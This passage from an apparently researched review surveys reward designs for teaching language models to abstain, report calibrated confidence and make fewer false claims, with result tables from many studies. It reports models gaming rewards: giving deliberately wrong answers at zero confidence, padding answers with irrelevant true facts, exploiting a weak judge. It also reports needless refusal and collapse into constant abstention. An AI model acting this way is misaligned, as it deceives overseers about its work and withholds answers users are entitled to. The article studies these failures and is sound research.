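| None, only a prompt | 39 | 55 | 6 | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56 | 44 | 0 | 66 | 34 | 0 |
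| Three-way reward, L = 1 | 35 | 12 | 54 | 39 | 4 | 57 |
| KARL | 43 | 17 | 41 | 58 | 10 | 33 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining but also gave fewer wrong answers, because it gave many more right ones. In the TruthRL experiment without documents, the same kind of reward increased errors. A right-or-wrong reward therefore reliably removes abstention, but whether total errors rise or fall depends on how much accuracy improves.

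KARL kept more right answers than the fixed three-way reward but also made more errors. This is partly because KARL treats a model as knowing an answer if any attempt in a group is correct, and then penalises abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right will get at least one correct answer in eight attempts 57% of the time. For Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, KARL answered 26% of questions correctly and 24% incorrectly, compared with 12% and 5% for the three-way reward. The three-way reward has the higher net score there, so KARL is not better for every user.

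The search-agent method, AWA-RL, estimates the chance of success, p, before abstention training begins. The basic reward for abstaining is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1 and p has a floor of 0.05. With γ = 1, answering has the higher expected reward when p is above 50%. With γ = 0.2, Zhang and colleagues' preferred setting, that threshold drops to about 25%. The method also lowers the abstention reward when the model refuses more often than expected and raises it when the model refuses too rarely. For the agent first trained on worked searches, errors fell from 44% to 28%, while right answers fell only from 55% to 53%. A fixed abstention reward of 0.2 gave a similar error rate, but right answers fell to 49%.

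*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the current group, but accounts for how many attempts it contains. It starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, updates on the right and wrong answers, and calculates the probability q that the model's true success rate is below 50%. The reward for abstaining is 0.5 · (2q − 1). A wrong answer gets an extra penalty if the model gave its words high probability.

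The three methods treat the group from the start of this section, with one right answer in six attempts, very differently. KARL treats the question as known and gives each abstention a reward of −1. CalibraRL puts q at 94%, so each abstention earns 0.44. If AWA-RL had estimated the same one-in-six chance, an abstention would earn about 0.30 and an attempt 0.17 on average. The methods disagree because each requires a different chance of success before it favors answering.

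CalibraRL's gains over TruthRL were uneven. Averaged over three sets of questions with retrieved documents, Llama 3 8B gave about 6 fewer wrong answers per 100 with CalibraRL than with TruthRL, but also 6 fewer right ones, so its net score did not change. Qwen2.5 7B gave about 4 fewer wrong answers and 2 more right ones. Replacing the adjustable abstention reward with a fixed reward of 0 lowered the net score by less than one point in both models.

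### Following a stated threshold

All of these methods set a fixed level of caution during training. Kalai and colleagues wanted a single model that changes its behaviour when the prompt states a different threshold. Reinforced Hesitation tried to train one by mixing penalties, but the model responded only weakly. A model trained with an earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, hardly responded at all.

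*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) attributes the earlier method's failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Most of the method's groups contained only one or two different rewards, so after the division, a threshold of 90% produced almost the same training signal as one of 10%. The paper's own method, RLEC, leaves out the division. This explanation fits the weak result from Reinforced Hesitation less well, because its puzzle experiments also used a version of GRPO without the division.

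Without the division, a few groups with large penalties can dominate an update at high thresholds. At a threshold of 90%, for example, the penalty is 9. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)^b and gradually raises b from 0 to 1 during training. At 90%, the reward for a right answer falls from 1 to 0.1, while the penalty for a wrong one shrinks from 9 to 0.9. The ratio between them stays the same, so the threshold does too. The model failed to distinguish the thresholds when the researchers held b at 1 throughout, and its abstention rates fluctuated sharply when they held b at 0.

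Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and factual questions. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, average abstention across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on attempted questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% threshold. Learning to abstain barely reduced the model's ability to answer. When the prompt asked for an answer to every question, its average accuracy was 46.6%, compared with 47.1% for a model trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

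RLEC worked much worse on obscure facts. On *SimpleQA Verified*, the 30-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time when it had to answer everything. Its reported shortfalls from the thresholds imply it was right on only about 9% of the questions it chose to attempt. It made fewer errors because it abstained more, but it barely distinguished answers it knew from those it didn't. He and colleagues suggest that confidence control is less effective when the model lacks a fact than when it may or may not solve a problem.

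### The cost in right answers

The table compares each method with a similar model trained without an incentive to abstain. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives the penalty above which the exchange is worthwhile. The tests differ in difficulty, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method and test | Right answers lost, per 100 | Wrong answers avoided, per 100 | Worthwhile if L exceeds |
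|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, Llama, no documents | 6 | 43 | 0.13 |
| TruthRL, Llama, with documents | 8 | 29 | 0.27 |
| Reinforced Hesitation at L = 1, mathematics | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| KARL, Llama, Natural Questions | 14 | 27 | 0.5 |
| AWA-RL, search agent after worked searches | 2 | 16 | 0.15 |
| CalibraRL, Llama, with documents | 18 | 32 | 0.6 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, trading answers for abstentions was worthwhile in every case. But some of the new abstentions replaced right answers, from about one in eight for TruthRL without documents to more than one in three for CalibraRL. Models also refused some questions needlessly before any of this training. Zhang and colleagues took Llama 3 8B before such training and sampled more responses to questions it had declined. On some of those questions, its attempts were almost always right.

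### New subjects and larger models

Most of the gains carry over to similar questions, but the right level of caution often does not. KARL trained its model on general questions, and its errors on biomedical ones still fell from 44% to 10%, while its right answers rose slightly. The fixed three-way reward cut errors further, to 4%, but also cut right answers from 56% to 39%. Reinforced Hesitation showed the same trade-off between errors and abstentions on an unseen set of medical questions after training on a different one.

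Transfer is weaker when the task changes more. In Gao and colleagues' tests on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems, the three-way reward led Llama to abstain on 28% of them, and its accuracy fell from 64% to 53%, compared with 63% under KARL. The older knowledge-feedback method transferred worst. With this method, Llama's right answers on multiple-choice science questions fell from 82% to 55%, and its wrong answers rose from 18% to 40%. CalibraRL's results depended on the training set. A model trained on trivia had a positive net score on Natural Questions but a slightly negative one on questions that require several facts.

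Evidence on the effect of model size is limited, since most of these models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. RLEC's 30-billion-parameter model followed thresholds better than its 4-billion-parameter one, missing them by an average of 8 percentage points instead of 11 across the eight tests. A larger model also starts with more right answers, so it is less likely to meet the first condition for collapse on the same questions. But developers usually give larger models harder questions and may want higher thresholds, and either choice can bring the condition back.

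## Can a model be rewarded for reporting its own uncertainty?

A model that abstains may be withholding an answer with a 45% chance of being right. It could instead answer every question and state how likely each answer is to be correct, letting the developer or user decide which answers to trust. Che and colleagues recommended this to avoid the collapse into constant abstention. The stated confidence has to be accurate, but ordinary reward models tend to score high confidence more favorably even when the answer is wrong. Researchers have therefore designed rewards that compare a model's stated confidence with whether its answer was right.

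### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence to the usual right-or-wrong reward:

R = v − (p − v)²

Here v is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer scores 0.19 and a wrong one scores −0.01.

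If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is

q · [1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − q) · p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so the model earns the most by stating the true chance that its answer is right. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. When the model states the true chance, its average reward is q², which is higher for answers more likely to be right. Suppose a model can choose between an answer with a 70% chance of being right and one with a 40% chance. With accurate confidence, the first earns 0.49 on average and the second 0.16. If the model claims to be certain of the first answer, its average reward falls to 0.40.

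This reward does not discourage guessing. An answer with a 5% chance of being right still earns a small positive reward on average, provided the model states a confidence below 10%.

### Why the Brier term fails alone

Without the v at the front, the reward is −(p − v)². A model that states its true chance of being right, q, then earns −q(1 − q) on average, or −0.21 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. It can get the maximum reward of 0 on every question by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. For example, it could answer "31 February" whenever it is asked for a birthday, which is useless even though the stated confidence is accurate. With v included, this strategy still earns 0, but a real attempt with accurate confidence earns q² on average.

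Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give a simple test for whether a proper scoring rule has this flaw. The test compares the scores of a right answer and a wrong answer, both given with 0% confidence. If the right answer scores lower, a model can gain by being wrong on purpose. Under the Brier term alone, the right answer scores −1 and the wrong one 0. Under R, both score 0, so R just passes. If a developer doubles the weight of the Brier term, the right answer scores −1 again, and a model with less than a 50% chance of being right scores higher on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

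Tan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, on questions of medium difficulty. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from two documents, and in the medium questions here one document is missing. The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, which more heavily penalises wrong answers given with near-certainty.

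| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA, one document missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong only | 75.5 | 39.4 | 42.5 |
| Brier term only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Right-or-wrong plus logarithmic score | 69.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Right-or-wrong plus double Brier term | 75.2 | 0.0 | 23.2 |
| Right-or-wrong plus Brier term (R) | 74.8 | 38.0 | 41.8 |

In this experiment, the same reward shaped both the answer and the confidence, but neither its Brier term nor its formatting bonuses gave the model a reason to answer correctly. In some cases the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The zeros therefore do not mean that training for calibration destroys knowledge. A developer can safely use the Brier term alone when the answers are already fixed. Damani and colleagues, for example, used it to train a separate model to rate a finished model's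 answers.

With the double Brier term, the model gave up mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong. On HotpotQA, its accuracy fell by about a sixth when both documents were present and by more than half when both were missing. This fits the 50% threshold in the theory. But on the hard BigMath questions, accuracy stayed at about 32%, although the theory predicts that the model would give up on many of them. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the problem appears in practice.

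A reward can pass their test and still lead to fewer right answers. One of their alternatives gives p for a right answer and p + log(1 − p) for a wrong one, so an error at 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points instead of 0.98. Rewards of this kind tended to make models less overconfident, which helps against confident falsehoods. But accuracy on the medium DeepMath questions was 23% with this reward and 38% with R.

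### Results on questions with missing documents

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with R and a version of GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions came with both necessary documents, a third with one and a third with neither. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, analysed what might be wrong with it and stated its confidence. The researchers also tested the model on six sets of questions it had not trained on, covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

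The table gives calibration error in percentage points. Separation is again the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Separation | Other tests: accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
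| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model rating the answers | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 | 0.58 |
| R | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had an accuracy of 63% and a calibration error of 37 points. These add up to 100, so its stated confidence must have been close to 100% on nearly every answer. Training with R nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

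A low calibration error can be misleading, because a model that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have had almost no error. The rise in separation to 0.69 is better evidence, whereas Leng and colleagues' corrections to PPO did not improve separation. Even at 0.69, the model still gives many wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

The reward improved calibration much more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. When the researchers asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write the same kind of analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with R had an error of 9 points even without the analysis, and its responses were less than half as long.

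The results in mathematics were similar. R reduced calibration error from 26 to 10 points and left accuracy at about 73%. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand, on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, improved calibration further. But it also reduced accuracy on other subjects from 51% to 44%, possibly because the model lost some of what it had learned earlier.

### Averaging over thresholds

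The same reward also follows from the idea of behavioural calibration. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried Explicit Risk Thresholding, which states a random threshold t in each training prompt. The resulting model hardly responded to the stated threshold and refused too often when errors carried no penalty.

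They then had the model state a confidence p and calculated how it would have scored at every threshold. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. (These are the partial-credit scores from the *Nature* experiment, doubled and reduced by 1, so the threshold stays the same.) The calculation treats the model as answering at thresholds up to p and abstaining at those above it. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average reward is

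p(2v − 1) + ∫ₚ¹ (2t − 1) dt = p(2v − 1) + p − p² = 2pv − p²

Since v is either 0 or 1, this equals v − (p − v)², which is R. For example, if the model states 70% confidence and is right, it earns 0.70 from the thresholds at which it answers and 0.21 from those at which it abstains, for a total of 0.91. Training with R is therefore equivalent to testing each answer against every error penalty at once, and nobody has to choose a penalty until the model is in use.

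Weighting the thresholds differently produces different proper scoring rules. Tan and colleagues proved that this method can produce every reward that passes their test, apart from constants added for right and wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with R on mathematics problems only, then tested it on SimpleQA and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. They also tried using the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward, as a measure of confidence.

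| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | Calibration error | Separation | SimpleQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 29% | 63 | 0.72 | 6% | 82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B trained with R | 40% | 18 | 0.90 | 6% | 46 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B with the PPO critic | 39% | 6 | 0.88 | 3% | 67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 16 | 0.71 | 44% | 10 | 0.84 |

In mathematics, the small model trained with R was much better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, although it solved far fewer problems. A copy trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward was 36% accurate, so learning to state confidence did not make the model worse at solving problems.

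### Calibration on new subjects

Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects independently of factual knowledge. Their model trained only on mathematics, and its separation on SimpleQA rose from 0.56 to 0.70, which supports part of this claim. But the trained model answered about 6% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 46 points, so its average stated confidence must have been around 50%. That is lower than the nearly 90% it stated before training, but it would still badly mislead a user. A model that stated 6% for every answer would have been far better calibrated.

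The model's calibration error on SimpleQA is about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45 points and higher than Grok 4's 31.

Damani and colleagues found a similar gap. Their model's calibration error was 3 points on HotpotQA, the source of its training questions, and 21 on the other tests. They also checked whether its confidence levels were consistent. If a question has only one right answer, the confidence levels for different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The model came close to meeting this limit on HotpotQA, but its totals often exceeded it on other subjects, as when a model gives 70% to one answer and 60% to another that contradicts it.

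Learning to rank answers by reliability therefore seems to transfer better than learning the right confidence values. A developer could correct the values with a small set of checked questions from the new subject, as a single temperature adjustment did for an early RLHF model. This correction would not improve the ranking, which a threshold also relies on.

### Confidence in ordinary words

People seldom express confidence in percentages, and readers also judge it from tone and detail. Linguistic calibration means matching the confidence that wording conveys to the chance of being right. In 2022, Mielke and colleagues did this for a chatbot by adjusting its wording to a separate estimate of its confidence. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues trained a model to write longer texts, rewarding it when they helped a reader give calibrated answers to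 related questions.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models against a listener, a second language model that decides whether to believe an answer. The first model gave ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The researchers removed the answer itself from each response, so that the listener had to judge how confident it sounded, and then compared the listener's decision with the correct answer. They ranked the outcomes as follows:

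1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

They turned these rankings into about 14,000 preference pairs and trained the model with DPO. Unlike ordinary RLHF, this method rewards the model for being convincing only when its answer is correct.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then showed answers from Mistral-7B to five people and left out the questions to which they already knew the answer.

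| Result with human listeners | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 31 | 30 |
| Rejected a right answer | 6 | 7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 32 | 17 |
| Questions in total | 79 | 78 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. The study was small, but its result agrees with a larger automatic test, in which separation rose from 0.54 to 0.74. On TruthfulQA, which was not part of the training, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, while the share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%. The model also abstained on about 25% of the trivia questions, up from less than 1%, although the training examples contained no abstentions. The researchers note that the more confident tone can be off-putting, as when the model added "Duh" after correctly giving the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

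More recent work has attached confidence to individual claims, which matters for long answers that mix true and false statements. Wu and colleagues had their model state a confidence for each step of a mathematics solution, although the reward depended only on the final answer. They tried two ways of combining these into an overall confidence. Multiplying them turns ten steps at 80% each into 11%, which may be accurate for the whole solution even if every step is overconfident. If they take the lowest instead, the model can express low overall confidence only by giving at least one step a low confidence, which encourages it to pick out the weakest step. When GPT-5 graded the steps, taking the lowest raised separation from 0.62 to 0.79, and multiplying raised it to 0.74.

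### Confessions

When a single reward covers both an answer and the confidence stated in it, a model may have an incentive to sound certain. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards honesty separately. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it receives an instruction to write a confession, which lists what the answer should have done, assesses whether it did so and mentions any uncertainties. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

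Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so it does not show how often the model confessed after breaking its instructions.

The results on hallucination are more informative. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, gives these averages for five hallucination tests:

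| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The model therefore confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also falsely confessed in about a fifth of the cases in which it had not hallucinated. These figures are approximate because the shares add up to only 95.3%. If a developer discarded every answer with a confession, hallucinations would fall from more than 40% of all responses to about 6% of those that remained, but 11 sound responses would be lost for every 39 hallucinations removed.

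A model cannot confess to an error if it has no sign that it made one. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* makes this point about invented facts that the model treats as true. OpenAI reports that nearly all missed confessions came from confusion, such as not recognising a mistake. The high confession rate suggests that the model had some sign of error in most hallucinations in these tests. It may have no such sign when it has learned a false statement from many documents.

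In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The model's answers became less accurate as it learned to exploit the judge, but its confessions became more accurate. Apparently, admitting the exploit was easier than denying it convincingly. This is encouraging for cases where nobody can check the answer, but the training used relatively little computation and data, and OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept.

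### Fewer falsehoods or labelled ones

Reporting uncertainty accurately does not in itself make a model say fewer false things. On HotpotQA, the model that Damani and colleagues trained with R gave 38 wrong answers per 100, about as many as the 37 from the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. In the human test of *LACIE*, 42 of 79 answers were not right before training, compared with 41 of 78 afterwards. Training mainly changed how many of those answers people believed. OpenAI likewise says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

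A confidence label can still make a hallucination less harmful, since a wrong birthday given with 5% confidence is hardly presented as fact. But this only helps if the label is accurate and the reader takes it into account.

Developers can also use the labels to remove falsehoods, by withholding answers below a chosen confidence. How well this works depends on the subject. Wu and colleagues report that with a 50% threshold, their model would either give a right answer or withhold a wrong one on 78% of BeyondAIME problems. It would therefore give at most 22 wrong answers per 100 problems, down from about 60 without a threshold. On SimpleQA, it would make the right decision on only 54% of questions, and would still give at least 40 wrong answers per 100 questions and no more than 6 right ones. At most about 11% of its answers would be right, far below the 50% that the threshold was meant to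 guarantee. RLEC, which learned to abstain at stated thresholds, had similar trouble with obscure facts.

Developers can also use a model's stated confidence to correct some errors, if they can have it answer each question several times. Damani and colleagues did this by counting each answer as a vote, weighted by the model's stated confidence in it. This gave higher average accuracy across seven tests than an ordinary majority vote.

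Ordinary benchmarks give little credit for accurate confidence labels. SimpleQA marks a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model hedges, so a developer who wants to improve the net score has to make the model abstain when its confidence is low.

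## Can the reward check the facts themselves?

Rewards for abstention and accurate confidence depend on knowing whether an answer is right, which is easy when a question has one short answer that can be checked against a key. A biography or an explanation of a disease can contain dozens of claims, and no key lists every acceptable version. Since 2023, researchers have trained models on scores from automatic fact-checkers. This has often reduced false claims substantially, but some of the models also learned to write answers that contained little information or included true but unrequested statements.

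### From an answer to a score

A typical checker first uses a language model to split the answer into atomic claims, each stating a single fact. It then searches Wikipedia or the web for relevant passages, and another language model decides whether they support each claim. Suppose a chatbot writes that Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist who was born in Paris in 1951. The checker would extract three claims and find support only for the birthplace, since Ma is a cellist born in 1955. The answer's precision, the share of its claims that the sources support, is one third.

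A developer can use precision as the reward in PPO or GRPO, or use it to rank several answers to the same prompt and train on the resulting pairs with DPO. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used DPO in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, which gives up to 45 pairs per person, and did much the same for questions about 150 medical conditions. They checked the claims against Wikipedia with a tool called FActScore.

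Another version scored claims without sources. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Ma plays, and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B.

| Training | Biographies: right / wrong claims | Precision | Medical answers: right / wrong claims | Precision |
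|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 64% |
| Meta's RLHF version | 19.0 / 6.4 | 75% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 64% |
| Pairs ranked with Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 90% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78% |
| Pairs ranked by the model's confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 85% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70% |

Tian and colleagues report that the Wikipedia method cut the error rate by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical answers, compared with the RLHF version. But Meta trained the RLHF version for general use, while Tian and colleagues trained theirs on these two tasks. When they applied their method to the RLHF version, the error rate fell by only about 33% and 13%.

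The checker has to rank the model's own answers for this to work well. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B retrieved documents, which raised the precision of its biographies from 39% to 55%. They then trained the model with DPO, using these biographies as the preferred answers and its unaided ones as the rejected answers. Without documents, the trained model's precision was only 24%. When they instead trained it on its own biographies ranked by FActScore, its precision was 42%. This agrees with Schulman's argument about training a model on facts it does not know.

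*FLAME* also tested ordinary preference training on the larger Llama 2 70B, with the model itself judging which answers followed instructions better. This made the answers more helpful but raised the number of wrong claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. Lin and colleagues then added pairs ranked by factuality, but only for requests that call for facts, such as a brief history of coffee, and not for requests like a story about a pig who goes to the moon. They also replaced the human-written examples for factual requests with the model's own answers. With both changes, wrong claims fell to 28.5, precision rose from 42.3% to 47.9%, and the answers were about as helpful as before.

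A preferred answer can contain falsehoods, and ordinary DPO makes them more probable along with the rest of the answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains only on the correct sentences in preferred answers and the incorrect ones in rejected answers. Raters who miss errors can also prefer the less factual of two answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses true-or-false labels to correct preference pairs that favour the less factual answer.

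### Why precision alone is a poor reward

Suppose one answer makes three claims, all true, and another makes 20, of which 18 are true. Their precision is 100% and 90%, so a reward for precision alone scores the first higher. The second contains 15 more true facts and two false ones, and many readers would prefer it. A model can raise its precision by stating only the few facts it is surest of, by keeping its claims too vague to be wrong, or by giving accurate facts that don't answer the question. For example, it would have perfect precision if it replied to every question with the same accurate encyclopedia article.

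Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta, combine precision with detail and relevance:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count, respectively.

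The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. On the first term, the three-claim answer now scores 3/4 (0.75) and the 20-claim answer scores 18/21 (0.86). An answer with no errors needs more than six claims to beat the 20-claim answer on this term. With λ at 0.1, the detail term widens the gap, bringing the totals before relevance to 0.89 and 1.15.

The Meta researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own most precise answers, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 prompts. The table gives averages over six tests of long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

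| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

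Training on precision alone did not reduce detail here, perhaps because of the 1 in the denominator, but it made the answers less relevant. Adding the detail term without the relevance term reduced relevance further. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" said that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

The relevance term fixed most of this. With μ at 0.1, beating the original model's answer adds as much to the reward as ten percentage points of precision. The researchers trained their main model with the precision and relevance terms but not the detail term, and it still made about 11 unsupported claims per answer. DPO on pairs ranked by precision reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but had a win rate of only 37.8%. The researchers had matched the two answers in each pair for length but had not checked them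 for relevance.

### Credit only when nothing is contradicted

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward, called binary retrieval-augmented reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. The three-claim answer therefore gets 1, and the 20-claim answer gets 0 if the pages contradict either of its false claims.

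This reward favours short answers even more strongly than precision does. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of not being contradicted, an answer with three claims earns the reward 86% of the time and one with 20 claims earns it 36% of the time. The main safeguard is β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In one test, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers when β was 0.001, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The researchers used 0.003 for Qwen3-4B and 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, so the right setting probably depends on the model.

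With the penalty in place, Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

The same reward can teach abstention on short questions. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, as much as a right answer. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 100% in the *Nature* experiment's partial-credit scoring, and a model trained only to maximise this reward could abstain every time. The β penalty prevents this too. When training fully maximises the RLHF objective, the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards stay in the same ratio as at the start. Suppose a model initially answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 60% of the time and abstains 10% of the time. Removing the wrong answers leaves 75% right answers and 25% abstentions. If it starts with 2% right answers, 88% wrong answers and 10%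 abstentions, it ends with 17% right answers and 83% abstentions. Abstention therefore grows most where the model is usually wrong, provided that it sometimes abstains at the start.

Real training only approximates this, but Qwen3-8B's results show the same pattern. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 per 100, and right ones from about 20 to 18. On the science questions in GPQA, wrong answers fell from 50 to 28 per 100, and right ones from about 49 to 44. These changes are worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 5% of the credit for a right one on PopQA, or 20% on GPQA.

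### Effects on general ability

The next table compares rewards for Qwen3-8B. The first two result columns each average two tests, and lower is better. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge replies to general instructions. The last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten ability tests |
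|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by precision | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The reward for general quality came from a language model that rated each answer from 0 to 10, and training on this reward made long answers less accurate. The researchers illustrate one reason with a sample answer in which correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1.

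VeriScore, the claim-by-claim checker that Meta also used, reduced false claims in long answers almost as much as the binary reward did. But the model trained with it wrote more superficial text, and its AlpacaEval score fell by 23%. Chen, Asai and colleagues do not mention a relevance term in their VeriScore reward, so the result does not show that the binary reward beats Meta's full reward. They also stopped training when a model's score on any ability test fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why the average held up. Mathematics and programming scores changed little with any of these rewards. The harm appeared mainly in open-ended replies, where a model has the most freedom to leave things out.

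In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) later found smaller benefits. They trained several models with a VeriScore reward and with the binary one, then measured a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward, but Qwen3-8B's stayed between 65 and 66. If training had removed only unsupported claims, as in the original experiment, Qwen3-8B's score should have risen. The gains therefore seem to depend on the prompts and other training details.

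Luo and colleagues also tried training models to abstain when unsure, which lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 30, because refusing a whole question loses the claims the model would have got right. To create training examples for their own method, they use VeriScore to label each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 to rewrite the final answer, removing or softening anything that rests on an unreliable step. After fine-tuning on these examples, the model labels its own steps before it answers. Qwen3-8B's score rose to 69.1, and further training with a stronger model as teacher raised it to 70.6.

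### Checklists for each question

None of the rewards above specifies what a good answer should contain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, give every training question its own checklist of required and optional points, written by two language models and merged by a third. Covering the required points earns up to 0.8, and the optional ones add up to 0.2 once the required ones are complete. The full reward is

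R = 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · W

where G is 1 if every sentence has support and 0 otherwise, C is the checklist score, and W is again 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist score | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 21% |
| Support only | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 11% |
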